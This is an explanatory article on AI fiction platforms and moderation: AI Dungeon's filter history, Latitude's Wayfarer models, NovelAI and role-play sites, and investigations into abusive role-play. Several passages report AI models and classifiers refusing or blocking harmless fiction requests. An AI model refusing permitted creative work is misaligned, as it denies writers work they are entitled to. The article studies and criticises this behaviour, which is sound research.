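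Violence caused most of these flags, and few of them were misreadings like the laptop case. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the guide to its current classifier, defines the violence category as content that "depicts death, violence, or physical injury". Crime dramas and realistic stories about field hospitals fit that definition. The guide's example is a still from a war film, which scores 0.86 for violence. OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals, not as automatic decisions to block. A fiction platform that ignores this advice will block many harmless stories even when the classifier is working as designed.

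Chatbots now refuse few ordinary requests that involve fiction. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues, 2026) examined 275,635 requests for stories sent to OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 to o1-mini, which are now old. The models refused about 1.9% of the requests without explicit content and about 23% of the explicit ones, which included body humour as well as sex. Explicit requests made up 43.5% of the total, so a good number of people met a refusal.

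Tests of newer models found similar or lower refusal rates for milder material. In *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?* (2026), models declined 74 of 2,000 requests to turn news articles into stories. About 42 of the refusals cited policy. Claude models accounted for 72 of the 74, GPT models for two and Gemini models for none, although each family received different articles. In *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (2026), six leading models declined to discuss books in only 0.07% of 40,800 tests, though they often added warnings instead. Half of the books were ones that people had tried to remove from American libraries, such as *Lolita* and *Beloved*. But discussing *Lolita* is a much easier request than writing a new scene in its style, so this result is weak evidence of what a novelist would experience.

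Separate moderation classifiers have improved less clearly. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 of them on a general safety test and found that many either blocked a lot of safe text or missed a lot of unsafe text. One of the most balanced, PolyGuard-8B, missed 9.58% of unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged 9.11% of safe ones. At those rates, the invented example's million inputs would produce 904 correct flags and about 91,000 wrong ones, so only 1% of flags would be right. Ordinary story text is probably easier to classify than a deliberately difficult test, but the error rate would have to be far lower before most flags were right.

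Some systems flag fewer harmless items by letting more harmful ones through. *Safety-Flag* (2026) found that general-purpose language models, when asked to moderate, wrongly flagged about a third of harmless items on average. Four specialised classifiers wrongly flagged fewer, but among them Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. Part of the measured error comes from disagreement about what counts as harmful. *GLiGuard* (2026) found that some apparent misses were personal accounts of accidents and sports injuries, which reasonable people might not consider unsafe.

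Filters still make the old kind of mistake too. GLiGuard's developers found that its genuine false positives came mainly from trigger words in harmless contexts. In *RELIANCE* (2026), a study of reproductive health information, OpenAI's current classifier flagged a question about how much kicking a pregnant woman should feel, putting it under "violence". The error is much like the one about the laptop, though this classifier is far more sophisticated than a regular expression.

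A platform in Latitude's position may also struggle to prohibit one narrow kind of story while allowing the rest. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) tested whether models apply the particular rule they receive. The models sometimes applied a broader standard of what is unsafe and blocked text that the rule permitted. Even if a platform writes an excellent policy, its moderation model could enforce a stricter one.

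So the problem has probably shrunk for people who ask a leading chatbot for an ordinary story, but much less for platforms that put a separate classifier between the model and the reader. These studies used different texts and definitions, so their results can't be combined into a single rate of improvement. The remaining errors can be very strange. In *MMDT* (2025), researchers showed Llama 3.2 a photograph of two people and asked for a five-sentence story about a doctor and a nurse, and it replied that it couldn't create sexually explicit content. When they asked for a story about one person who was good at maths and one who wasn't, it urged them to seek help if they were considering suicide.

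In the most recent case, from game design, *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (Koenitz, Barbara and Eladhari, 2026) tested a range of models on several dozen tasks for interactive stories, such as writing dialogue and inventing puzzles. The safety filter on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 blocked four harmless tasks, including two puzzles, as "violative cyber content". The researchers retried them several times, with the same result.

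## What limits remained on AI Dungeon's stories after 2021?

In mid-August 2021, Latitude announced a new arrangement with OpenAI. Until then, players could not continue if their input triggered OpenAI's filter. Under the new arrangement, that input would go to one of Latitude's own models, which would write the next passage. In a statement reproduced by Techdirt, Latitude promised play "without broader filters that go beyond Latitude's content policies". The ban on sexual content involving minors remained because it was one of those policies. Manual review ended the same month.

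If OpenAI's filter flagged a scene, such as the one where the medic cuts open Hale's shirt, the player no longer reached a dead end. One of Latitude's own models wrote that turn instead. Latitude warned that its models would respond more slowly, and they probably told worse stories too. An undated Latitude roadmap, apparently from late 2021 or soon after, lists a new version of its Griffin model built on GPT-J, an open-weight model with about 6 billion parameters. The largest GPT-3 has 175 billion. Latitude didn't say which model handled the flagged scenes, but if it was one of this size, players got weaker prose in them.

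### A change of supplier

Latitude later replaced OpenAI as its main supplier with AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer of language models. AI21 Labs' *How Latitude scaled production of their gaming worlds while reducing costs* (2022) attributes the switch to OpenAI's rules on violence, which got in the way of quests, swords and fights, and to the cost of running large models for thousands of daily players. Latitude began with AI21's biggest model, with 178 billion parameters, then moved to one with 17 billion after tests suggested the game didn't need the larger one.

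AI21 wrote this article to attract customers, so its praise of its own work is weak evidence. The complaint about violence does match Latitude's account of OpenAI's filters. But the August arrangement had already given Latitude a way around those filters, so cost may have mattered more than the article suggests.

AI Dungeon also returned to OpenAI's models. Latitude's *Product Updates* records that the default model for new subscribers later changed from an AI21 model to ChatGPT. Relying on OpenAI was less risky than in 2021, because players who ran into ChatGPT's limits could switch to another model. Latitude wrote in 2023 that its systems no longer depended on a single provider. This may have given players as much freedom as any change to the filter, because one supplier's rules no longer applied to the whole game.

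### Private stories

Latitude set out its current policy, the Walls Approach, in a 2022 blog post. The AI has a boundary it is not supposed to cross, but nothing happens to a player whose story reaches it. AI Dungeon says there are no flags or bans in private play, and that humans never review cases where the AI hits the boundary.

This removes the worst injustice of 2021, when players lost their accounts over passages the AI had written. It also makes a mistaken flag much less serious, because the software can usually show another passage.

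The exact boundary is harder to identify because Latitude describes it in several ways. Its article on moderation refers to content that "promotes or glorifies" the sexual exploitation of children. Its *Community Guidelines* also cover content "suggesting" it. The help page on safety settings calls the filter SCIM, for "Sexual Content Involving Minors". Latitude's *What is Private, Unlisted, and Published Content?* says that the filter stops "extremist content", a term that normally means something else.

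These differences matter to people who write about their own childhood abuse. A story that portrays the abuse as horrific doesn't promote or glorify it, so the wording in the moderation article would allow the story. A classifier for sexual content involving minors might still block it.

When this filter stops a story, the player sees a pop-up with a button for reporting a mistaken block. According to AI Dungeon, pressing it lets the player continue and sends the story anonymously for review. The company doesn't say whether the player gets the blocked passage or a new one, or whether a person reviews the story. The button seems hard to reconcile with the promise that humans never review these cases, though it is consistent with the narrower promise that staff read private text only with permission or when players submit it. A player who just wants to continue could easily press the button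 without thinking of it as submitting the story.

Players also set their own limits on the AI, starting from a default setting called Safe, which is meant to prevent sexual, hateful, violent or "triggering" content. Safe would probably restrict the medic's story until the player switched to Mature. The setting applies to the whole account, so someone who wants one gentle story and one brutal one has to keep changing it. Another setting controls which published stories appear in searches. Latitude kept the two separate because some players like writing NSFW stories but don't want to see other people's.

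Players can no longer use Banned Words, a feature that let them list words the AI should avoid. They had used it to keep out clichés, sexual content, witchcraft, or modern technology in a historical fantasy. AI Dungeon removed it partly because newer models didn't support logit biases, which are adjustments to the probability of particular tokens. Players now write instructions to the AI instead. An instruction can cover a whole topic, which a word list can't, but the model may not follow it.

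### Published stories

Published stories have stricter rules than private ones. The guidelines set age ratings and ban some subjects at any rating, including incest, bestiality and non-consensual sex. In 2021, players found that the test filter blocked bestiality in private stories too, so the limits on private stories seem to cover fewer subjects now.

AI Dungeon's guidelines apply these rules to fantasy in unusual detail. They allow sex with a vampire, because vampires have human intelligence and don't rot, but not with a zombie. They also make an exception to the ban on hateful content so that authors can write dwarves who loathe elves.

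Some of the wording seems too broad for serious fiction. The guidelines prohibit anything that "alludes to" a listed subject, and rape is on the list. A moderator who read that rule literally could reject a courtroom drama about a rape trial, even if it never described the crime. The author could still play it privately or send friends a link, because the guidelines exempt unlisted work made for personal use.

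Latitude also revises the ratings. In November 2025 it moved intense body horror and sexualised uniforms from Mature to Unrated, so a story could move to a higher category even if its author hadn't changed it. A scenario that tells the AI to make the game unforgiving and emphasise death must be rated at least Mature.

A story's rating affects who comes across it but not what the AI writes, so someone who plays a Mature scenario with the AI set to Safe gets Safe text. Frequent or particularly serious violations in public content can lead to a ban from the whole platform, which also ends the author's access to their private stories.

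### How much do spare candidates help?

AI Dungeon generates several candidate passages per turn so that players seldom notice its filter. Latitude has also used this technique to improve its stories. According to AI21 Labs, a mode called Hydra generated several responses and chose the best, and the lower cost of the 17-billion-parameter model let Latitude experiment with Hydra.

Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 5% of harmless passages, and the model writes three candidates per turn. If the errors are independent, the filter would block all three about once in 8,000 turns (0.05³). Someone who plays 200 turns in an evening would see an error message about once in 40 evenings. With one candidate per turn, they would see about ten every evening.

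In practice, when one candidate for a scene fails, the others tend to fail too. AI Dungeon tells players that with most models their first few retries will be similar, because the software generated them at the same time. It suggests changing a detail of the story, such as its last word, to get something different.

In a slightly more realistic example, nine turns in ten contain nothing likely to trigger the classifier, and it makes no errors on them. The remaining tenth involve blood or bare skin, and there the classifier wrongly blocks half of all harmless candidates. The average error rate is still 5%, but the filter now blocks all three candidates in 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25% of turns, a hundred times the earlier figure.

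| Candidates per turn | Turns with no passage to show | Messages in 200 turns |
|---|---|---|
| One | 5% | 10 |
| Three, with independent errors | 0.0125% | 0.025 |
| Three, with errors that depend on the scene | 1.25% | 2.5 |
| Three nearly identical passages | 5% | 10 |

Even in the third row, the spare candidates prevent three-quarters of the interruptions. All the remaining interruptions occur in the difficult scenes, where one turn in eight would fail. An average for the whole platform would hide the difference between a player writing about a field hospital, who could see the message often, and one running a fictional bakery, who might never see it.

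Spare candidates also make it more likely that prohibited text gets through. Suppose every candidate for a scene breaks the rule, and the filter misses 5% of such passages. With one candidate, the player sees prohibited text 5% of the time. With three independent candidates, the software shows whichever one the filter misses, so the chance rises to 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. If the candidates resemble each other, the chance is closer to 5%. A platform that uses this method therefore needs a stricter filter than one that doesn't. A stricter filter wrongly blocks more passages, but players won't notice many of these mistakes because the software can show another candidate instead.

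All these rates are invented. Latitude said in 2023 that players rarely had issues with its filters, but it didn't publish an error rate or say how many candidates it generates.

### When the model itself declines

A model can still produce a refusal when no filter has blocked the scene. AI Dungeon tells players that its filter isn't responsible if the story itself contains a line such as "I'm sorry, but I can't continue". It calls the line a "model hallucination" that some models produce because of "censored training data".

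The company is right to distinguish refusals from its filter, but its explanation for the refusals is doubtful. Gaps in the training data would make a model vague about violence, but wouldn't make it apologise. The apology more likely comes from behavioural training.

AI Dungeon's advice fits this second explanation better. The company recommends trying again, then adding a line such as "You are a writing assistant" to the instructions. Neither step would give a model knowledge it lacked, but both can make a learned apology less likely.

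Refusals can be hard for developers to remove. Nous Research fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 to make Hermes 3, partly to get rid of them, but AI Dungeon says that this "didn't quite succeed". The 70-billion-parameter version is known for refusing mature or violent scenes, and it sometimes refuses in stories that contain neither. It refuses much less when the prompt calls it a storytelling assistant instead of a dungeon master. AI Dungeon estimates that the same change stops nearly all refusals in the 405-billion-parameter version. These are impressions from staff and players, and nobody seems to have counted how often either version refuses.

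A model's developer can also add its own filter, which can stop even a very capable model from finishing a story. Koenitz and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5 the second-highest average score on their interactive-fiction tasks, although its safety filter had blocked four of them. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 refused to draw a map for a game about escaping from a mental hospital.

### How Latitude made Wayfarer

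Players also complained about a problem that no filter setting could fix. They told Latitude "over and over" that modern models were too nice and never let their characters fail or die. *Wayfarer-12B*, the page for a model Latitude released in January 2025, attributes this to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which it says has steered the vast majority of models away from darkness, violence and conflict.

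Latitude fine-tuned Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter base model from Mistral, in two stages. The first stage used 180,000 chat-formatted examples of instructions and responses. A base model needs this kind of training to follow a player's instructions reliably.

In the second stage, Latitude used equal parts role-play and simulated text adventures. It based the adventures on published AI Dungeon scenarios in which players create a character, with one language model acting as the narrator and another as the player. Latitude played out each scenario with five types of player, varying details such as the character's faction and starting place, to produce five different stories.

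Neither model had access to the other's reasoning, so the player could surprise the narrator, as a real player does. A single model writing both parts could have planned the hero's choices and the world's response together, which would have made it easy to arrange a rescue.

Each adventure ended after 8,000 tokens, a little over five thousand words, or when the main character died. Including deaths mattered because a model trained only on adventures whose heroes survived would learn that heroes survive. Latitude describes the result as pessimistic, with frequent failure and no "plot armor", the protection that keeps a main character alive. In the sample exchange on its page, a player peers into the darkness and a grue, the monster from the early text adventure *Zork*, eats them at once.

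In the medic's story, Wayfarer should be more likely to let Hale bleed to death while the player looks for a bandage. But Latitude trained it only on stories told in the second person and present tense, and it handles other styles poorly. AI Dungeon suggests that players who want less conflict remove the words "dungeon master" from their instructions and add phrases like "slice of life", but warns that even this may not work. The training replaced a bias against conflict with a bias toward it, though players can choose between models with either bias.

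Latitude says it released Wayfarer's weights because players reacted even more positively than it expected, but this is a company's report about its own product. AI Dungeon also says that many paying users choose Wayfarer even though it is free, which would be stronger evidence if the company gave a number.

### The later models

Latitude also made a larger Wayfarer from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, according to AI Dungeon. It then continued the line with Harbinger, built on a Mistral model that already followed instructions. The hosting company Featherless dates Harbinger to May 2025 in its listing, *Harbinger-24B* (2025). According to Latitude's *Harbinger-24B*, the company first fine-tuned the model on adventures like Wayfarer's and on role-play, after rewriting the data to remove common AI clichés. It then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which resembles RLHF but trains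 the model directly on pairs of responses, one preferred to the other. The preference data came from users. Latitude reports that this made the stories more coherent and kept their "unforgiving essence".

Wayfarer 2 followed in August 2025, according to the date in Featherless' *Wayfarer-2-12B* (2025). In the first Wayfarer, mainly the player's character was in danger. According to Latitude's *Wayfarer-2-12B*, any character can die in the new version, and the story moves more slowly and in more detail. Latitude also added role-play transcripts with a balance of positive and negative feeling, which suggests that it didn't want the stories to be entirely bleak.

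Meanwhile, Latitude was making a gentler model. Latitude's *Hearthfire 24B* describes a model for quiet, everyday stories that keeps the underlying Mistral model's warmth and tends to be cooperative, which some players evidently wanted even though others complained about it. Equinox-31B, from May 2026, combines the two approaches. Latitude's *Equinox-31B* says the company fine-tuned Google's Gemma 4 on a balance of data from Wayfarer 2 and Hearthfire, and recommends Harbinger or Wayfarer 2 to players who want the grimmest stories.

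### Did RLHF make the models too nice?

Latitude is making two claims, that most models avoid darkness and that RLHF is the reason. Research supports the first better than the second.

*Lighting Up or Dimming Down?* (2026), a study of writing with language models, separates some of the things "too nice" can mean. Sycophancy is excessive agreement with the user, so whatever the medic tries on Hale works. Tone policing softens strong emotion, so Hale winces when he ought to scream. Moralising adds an unrequested lesson, perhaps a closing thought about the futility of war. Wayfarer's training on failure and death mostly targets sycophancy, so a model could let Hale die and still moralise about his death.

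Villains are a good test of whether a model is too nice, because such a model should play them badly. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) concludes that safety training weakens models' portrayals of villains and morally ambiguous characters. An inability to be nasty doesn't fully explain the problem, though, because the study lists Detta Walker, a violent and cruel character from Stephen King's *The Dark Tower*, among the five characters whose portrayals lost the fewest marks. Poor portrayals of villains also don't prove that safety training is the cause, since a schemer who hides his motives may be harder to write than a hero who states them openly.

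Some of the blandness could date from before RLHF. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025) found that GPT-4o-mini wrote very similar stories in which little changed. According to the paper, developers had already filtered the web pages used to train such models, removing pornography and hate speech but also legitimate pages about same-sex marriage. Researchers studying a collection of books had counted flirtation, threats and insults as toxic language, and the paper remarks that a novel without these would be rather dull. Its account of GPT-4o-mini's later training is less reliable, because it wrongly places the model in OpenAI's o-series of reasoning models.

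The most direct evidence comes from *Narrative Flattening* (2026), which compared base models with versions that had further training. It found that the further training reduced the variety of themes, emotions and styles in the models' fiction, and that stories lost contrast as they went along. It also compared the models' fiction with three kinds of human writing: fiction from *The New Yorker*, stories written to prompts, and stories from public platforms. With further training, the models' fiction moved furthest from *The New Yorker* and ended up closer to ordinary popular fiction.

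This supports players who find chatbots' stories mechanical, but Wayfarer's consistently pessimistic stories might not fix the problem, because a story in which everything always goes wrong can be as flat as one in which everything goes right. The base models didn't write like people either. Their writing was too emotional and its style was unstable, so the later training may have removed some bad writing along with the variety.

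*Narrative Flattening* also doesn't show that RLHF was responsible. Human raters may reward conventional stories, but the study suggests other possible causes too, such as instruction examples written in businesslike prose and training on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Latitude trained Harbinger with a close relative of RLHF and says the model stayed unforgiving, which counts against blaming the method itself. The outcome presumably depends on whose preferences the developer uses. People who rate a chatbot's answers tend to want something helpful and inoffensive, while people who play AI Dungeon may well prefer stories that put their characters in danger.

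*The Rise of Darkness* (2025) tested the effect of training data more directly. The researchers identified 21 villains in a set of 95 characters and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on role-play data, varying the share of villains' dialogue from 0% to 50%. As the share rose, the model steadily improved on several measures of role-play, including knowledge of the characters and imitation of their style, but its safety scores fell just as consistently.

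The experiment used one small model and didn't test whether stories broke AI Dungeon's rule. But it suggests that training a model on cruel characters can also change its other behaviour. Latitude doesn't report any safety tests on the pages for Wayfarer or its successors. If these models are also less cautious about the one thing AI Dungeon prohibits, the separate filter has to catch more. People who download the models and run them at home don't have that filter.

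## What do platforms built on unfiltered models allow?

People use "unfiltered" to mean either that no software checks the text or that the model hasn't learned to refuse. A service can have one without the other, since a model that has learned to refuse may do so even where there is no filter.

### How NovelAI began

NovelAI was a direct response to the backlash against AI Dungeon's filter. Its small team had a working prototype within two days of starting to work together, according to a customer profile by CoreWeave, which rents it computers. CoreWeave dates the launch to late April 2021, no more than a few days after Latitude began testing the filter.

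NovelAI had nothing for people to use when it launched. Utah Business noted that thousands of people joined its Discord server before the project had reached even an alpha release, an early version for testers. NovelAI opened its beta to subscribers on 16 June. People could load their old story files and continue them, which mattered to players who had spent months with the same characters.

CoreWeave reported that NovelAI had 40,000 registered users and more than 10,000 active subscribers within about nine months of its start, while it was still running its second model. CoreWeave was a supplier to NovelAI and published the figures to advertise its own services. Even if the figures are accurate, 40,000 is at most 4% of the million or more people who had been playing AI Dungeon each month. The angriest players moved, and many were willing to pay, but most of AI Dungeon's audience either stayed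 or went somewhere else.

### Why the supplier lost its veto

NovelAI started with GPT-Neo, a model from the research group EleutherAI. Because NovelAI ran its own copy, EleutherAI could not scan stories, change the model or cut off access, as OpenAI could with Latitude.

NovelAI still depends on other companies, such as CoreWeave, which could end its contract. But NovelAI could then take the same model to another hosting company, whereas Latitude could not have taken GPT-3 anywhere. Payment firms and governments have a different kind of power, which open weights do not reduce. A model's licence can also restrict its use. Weiss and Sternlicht (2024) noted in *Meta and OpenAI have spawned a wave of AI sex companions* that Meta's terms for its open-weight model Llama 2 prohibit content that exploits children, but they found it unclear how Meta would enforce this. A Meta spokesperson said the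 company could revoke licences, but gave no example of having done so.

NovelAI says in its FAQ that it avoids ChatGPT because open models let it experiment and add features, and that its own models give it even more freedom to do so. One result is Phrase Bias, which makes the model more or less likely to use particular words. It is more flexible than Banned Words, a similar feature that AI Dungeon has discontinued.

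Users also gain some protection against losing a model they like. When NovelAI retired its first model, it published the weights for anyone to download.

### Which models NovelAI made itself

NovelAI's *Models* lists every writing model the company has offered. The table leaves out two experimental versions of Euterpe, one for Japanese and one for computer code.

| Model | Released | Starting point | Parameters |
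|---|---|---|---|
| Calliope | June 2021 | GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion |
| Sigurd | June 2021 | GPT-J | 6 billion |
| Euterpe | January 2022 | Fairseq | 13 billion |
| Krake | March 2022 | GPT-NeoX | 20 billion |
| Clio | May 2023 | Trained from scratch | 3 billion |
| Kayra | July 2023 | Trained from scratch | 13 billion |
| Erato | September 2024 | Llama 3 | 70 billion |
| GLM-4.6 | October 2025 | Offered without changes | 355 billion |
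| Xialong | March 2026 | GLM-4.6 | 355 billion |

(NovelAI's page dates Calliope to July 2021. That must be a slip, since the page also says the model came out alongside the service, which opened in June.)

NovelAI has trained only two of these models itself, Clio and Kayra, both in 2023. It made the first four by fine-tuning other developers' models on fiction. CoreWeave says Sigurd was fine-tuned on novels and short stories. Clio and Kayra were each trained on roughly 1.6 trillion tokens, and their context windows of 8,192 tokens were four times as large as those of the earlier models.

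NovelAI then went back to adapting other developers' models, presumably because of the cost. To make Erato, it continued training Meta's Llama 3 on its own text for hundreds of billions of tokens, then fine-tuned the result on stories. The continued training alone used more computing power than training Kayra from scratch. NovelAI's largest fine-tune, Xialong, has 27 times as many parameters as Kayra.

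NovelAI is therefore less independent than the phrase "our own models" suggests. Nobody can withdraw a model it already has, but to keep up it needs other developers to go on publishing new ones. It also lags some way behind them. Its newest model uses GLM 4.6, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, but the GLM series had reached version 5.4 by late November 2026 (Willison, 2026).

An adapted model can also keep behavior from its earlier training. NovelAI describes plain GLM-4.6 as an "instruct model", one its developer has already trained to follow instructions, and warns that it "may sometimes behave in undesirable ways". NovelAI doesn't say whether this includes refusals. It says that Xialong, unlike models trained with reinforcement learning, gives genuinely different results when a user asks for another attempt. This claim is a little odd because Xialong starts from GLM-4.6, and developers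 of instruct models usually use reinforcement learning. Perhaps NovelAI means that its fine-tuning on stories undid the effect, but it gives no measurements.

### What NovelAI restricts

NovelAI's help pages don't describe any filter on private text. The company's general rules are in separate terms of service. It would struggle to enforce any rule about the content of private stories, because it encrypts stored stories and says it can't read them. The law still applies to what people write there, and NovelAI tells users they are responsible for checking that anything they publish doesn't infringe copyright.

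NovelAI's restrictions on public work are much stricter. It runs a gallery called Explore, where users share images made with its separate image generator. The gallery bans all NSFW content and copyrighted characters, and staff review every post before it appears. It also excludes images made with certain tools, including those that start from an uploaded picture, because they are harder to moderate and easier to misuse.

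AI Dungeon also treats private and published work differently, but the difference is greater at NovelAI, which seems not to check private work at all and allows no adult content in its gallery. AI Dungeon is the better choice for a writer who wants to show a brutal war story to strangers, at least until NovelAI adds text to Explore, as it says it plans to.

### Running a model at home

People who don't want to depend on any company's rules can run an open-weight model on their own computer. The security company UpGuard (2025) describes llama.cpp, a free program that makes this fairly easy. Some people add SillyTavern, a chat interface that can connect to a model at home or to a paid service.

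Hobbyists also make their own models. A community fine-tune is an open-weight model that someone outside the original company has trained further, often on fiction or role-play. A merge combines the parameters of several fine-tuned versions of one model, in the hope of getting the strengths of each. The makers share these models for free under names such as Midnight-Rose-70B.

When users run a downloaded model on their own computers, no software checks the text unless they install some. The model is then unfiltered in the first sense but not necessarily in the second, because its training can still lead it to refuse requests. Hermes 3 might refuse to describe Hale's wound, while Latitude's Wayfarer would probably describe it.

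The main obstacle to running a model at home is hardware. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes. Compressing it to half a byte per parameter reduces that to 35 gigabytes, with some loss of quality, but few gaming graphics cards have even that much memory. Compressed the same way, Xialong would need nearly 180 gigabytes, while Wayfarer, with 12 billion parameters, needs about 6, so many home computers can run it.

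### Chub and JanitorAI

Role-play sites are closer to Character.AI. Users write "character cards", which describe a character and a situation, and other people chat with the character. Chub AI's founder, who goes by Lore, told Weiss and Sternlicht that he created the site because of what Character.AI wouldn't allow. It opened in March 2023 as a place to share cards. That July it added a paid chat service using Llama 2, starting at $5 a month, and Lore said it was soon earning at a rate of more than $1 million a year.

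Before Llama, many small companies had offered sexual chatbots that ran on OpenAI's models, and OpenAI kept cutting off their access. Meta's Llama solved that problem for them, as GPT-Neo had for NovelAI. The founders of eight such sites, including Chub and JanitorAI, told the reporters that they used or had used Meta's models. Chub's homepage advertised directly to people OpenAI had banned.

Chub is "unfiltered" in nearly every sense. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, required it to describe its safeguards for July to September 2025. eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* reports that all of Chub's models were community fine-tunes, 56% of which Chub had trained further itself. Chub's terms prohibited child sexual abuse material. To enforce this, it checked what users typed against a list of banned words and phrases, but on only 56% of its models.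 It didn't check what any model wrote, and it had no dedicated safety staff.

These percentages would fit nine models, five with the word list and four with nothing. A word list has all the weaknesses of AI Dungeon's first filter, and Chub's covered only the user's side of the conversation. eSafety didn't test what companies told it, so the real safeguards could have been weaker, though a company would have little reason to invent such an unflattering account. Chub blocked Australian users from 1 October 2025.

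JanitorAI has its own model, described in its *JLLM Guides*, but also lets users connect an outside model through an API. The connected model may refuse to write a scene that the site allows. The outside supplier also receives the text and can apply its own rules, so users who connect a company's model are again subject to the outside control that NovelAI was founded to escape.

JanitorAI also has a long list of rules. Its *Content Guidelines Glossary* covers subjects from cannibalism to war and real dictators, though many of the rules regulate a theme without banning it. Its *Content Guidelines* prohibit any sexual or romantic content between blood relatives.

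The strictest rules concern children. JanitorAI's *Minor Related Content* rules, last revised in June 2026, bar users from creating or playing a character under 18, even in a wholesome story with no romance. Children may appear only in the background. A card may mention that the user has a ten-year-old daughter who loves cats, but it may not give her much to do or significant dialogue in the opening message.

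JanitorAI's written rules allow children no more than a passing mention in a story. The scene of a mother hugging her children before work, which AI Dungeon's filter spoiled in 2021, would break those rules if it gave the children a larger part. The restriction is understandable because, on a site full of sexual role-play, excluding child characters is much easier than judging what each story does with them. But it also forbids many family stories that AI Dungeon accepts, despite JanitorAI's reputation for being uncensored.

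JanitorAI permanently bans users who play a character under 18. Moderators treat a character as a minor if the description gives that overall impression, whatever age the author states, and they don't explain decisions in detail. AI Dungeon no longer punishes private play this way, so although JanitorAI may check less of the text automatically, users who misjudge its rules have more to lose.

### What users gained and what they gave up

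Users of these services can write about violence, sex and abuse with much less risk that software will interrupt them. On NovelAI they also don't have to worry about a sudden change in a supplier's policy. CoreWeave says that authors were the largest group among NovelAI's early users, and that others came for text adventures or for the company of a character who wouldn't judge them. One user told CoreWeave that writing with NovelAI had brought him closer to his father, who had always wanted to write. His testimonial appeared in an advertisement, but it illustrates that not everyone who leaves a filtered service is looking for pornography.

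At first, these platforms gave up a great deal of quality. GPT-3's largest version had about 65 times as many parameters as NovelAI's Calliope, which could use only a short stretch of the story at a time. The gap is smaller now. NovelAI's two GLM models have context windows of at least 28,672 tokens, more than three times the maximum still listed in its FAQ. But AI Dungeon's top subscribers still get context windows several times larger.

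NovelAI costs between $10 and $25 a month and has no free version beyond a trial of 50 text generations, while AI Dungeon can be played for free. Running a model at home avoids the subscription but takes patience and, for the larger models, an expensive computer. SillyTavern can use NovelAI's models, but according to its documentation, each reply is limited to 150 tokens, or about a hundred words.

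Users of unfiltered platforms also give up protection from the model's own output. If the model turns an innocent scene sexual, as AI Dungeon's sometimes did, a service that doesn't check the output will show them the result. On NovelAI, the writer can delete the passage and try again. An unwanted scene is a small nuisance for an adult novelist, but it would be a much bigger problem for a child or for someone using fiction to recover from abuse.

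### What investigators found

Several investigations have found sexual role-play involving child characters on lightly controlled services. They measured different things, and their numbers are easy to misuse.

Weiss and Sternlicht found more than 500 such scenarios on Chub, including the most popular ones on the site. Lore told them that he moderated the pictures on character cards heavily but not the text prompts, though they found that many of the pictures were sexually explicit. He compared the site to Archive of Our Own, a large fan-fiction library where similar material has been disputed for years. The comparison is fair for the written cards but weaker for the chats, because Chub's models compose new scenes for each user.

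A year later, the network-analysis company Graphika searched for character bots active on 31 January 2025. Its report *Character Flaws* counted 7,140 on Chub labelled as sexualised underage girls, and about 4,000 labelled as underage and capable of sexual scenarios involving abuse. It found just over 100 altogether across Character.AI, JanitorAI, SpicyChat and CrushOn.AI.

The reporters and Graphika counted differently, so their figures don't show that Chub's collection grew twentyfold in a year. The gap of about a hundred to one between Chub and the other four sites is more informative, but it probably exaggerates the difference because Graphika searched for revealing terms. Where moderators remove such characters, their makers use odd spellings or leave the age vague, so a search misses more of them. Graphika also didn't chat with any of these bots, so it counted what people had posted,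 not what the models would write. On Character.AI, a filter still screens the replies of a bot with an abusive description.

Confirmed reports give the opposite ranking. In the three months that eSafety examined, Character.AI confirmed 1,527 reports about child sexual exploitation and Chub confirmed 47, all about drawings. Character.AI has far more users, and people who enjoy a site's abusive content are unlikely to report it, so the difference doesn't make Character.AI thirty times worse. All 47 of Chub's reports came from "trusted flaggers", organisations or people with recognised expertise, so apparently no ordinary user's complaint to Chub led to a confirmed breach.

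Graphika also examined what the people who build these bots think. It collected 20,000 popular posts from each of eight Reddit forums, including "CharacterAIrunaways". Users there broadly agreed that children shouldn't be on sites with adult content. They disagreed about fictional characters who are minors, which some considered unacceptable. Users on a technology board of the anonymous forum 4chan showed little concern.

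UpGuard's analysis is the only one here that recorded what people typed. In March 2025 it found about 400 llama.cpp servers exposed to the internet at any given time. Because of careless settings, 117 of them let anyone read the text users sent to the model. Most of these 117 were running tests or idle, with 50 showing a standard physics question and 44 showing nothing. Three were running long erotic role-plays.

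Two of those three were busy, so UpGuard recorded their prompts once a minute for 24 hours without sending any of its own. After removing duplicates, it had 952 messages. It sorted them by their first 100 characters, which usually describe the scenario, and found 108 scenarios. Five involved sex with fictional children aged 7 to 12.

The five scenarios were just under 5% of the 108, but all 108 came from two servers on one day. UpGuard chose those servers because they were busy and badly secured. It couldn't tell how many people were using them, although 108 scenarios in a day are more likely to come from small public services than from one person at home. It also didn't report how many of the 952 messages belonged to the five scenarios. AI Incident Database's *Users of llama.cpp servers* overstates the number of role-play scenarios as "hundreds".

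404 Media's *Hacked ‘AI Girlfriend’ Data Shows Prompts Describing Child Sexual Abuse* reported that users of Muah.ai, a companion site that advertised "uncensored" partners, had tried in many instances to create chatbots for abusive role-play with child characters. The report drew on prompts in data stolen from the site, which don't establish whether the site produced what users asked for.

Together, these findings are good evidence that some people seek out such role-play wherever controls are light and share characters openly where nobody removes them. They don't reliably show how common it is on any service or in unfiltered fiction generally. Most of the scenarios on UpGuard's two servers did not involve children.

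### Does this apply to NovelAI?

None of these investigations examined NovelAI. The three models that UpGuard found running erotic role-play were community models, not NovelAI's. Graphika's method wouldn't work on NovelAI because it has no public catalogue of stories or characters to search.

Still, some people have very likely used NovelAI this way. Its first users came largely from AI Dungeon, and the few players there who wanted the prohibited material had an obvious reason to move too.

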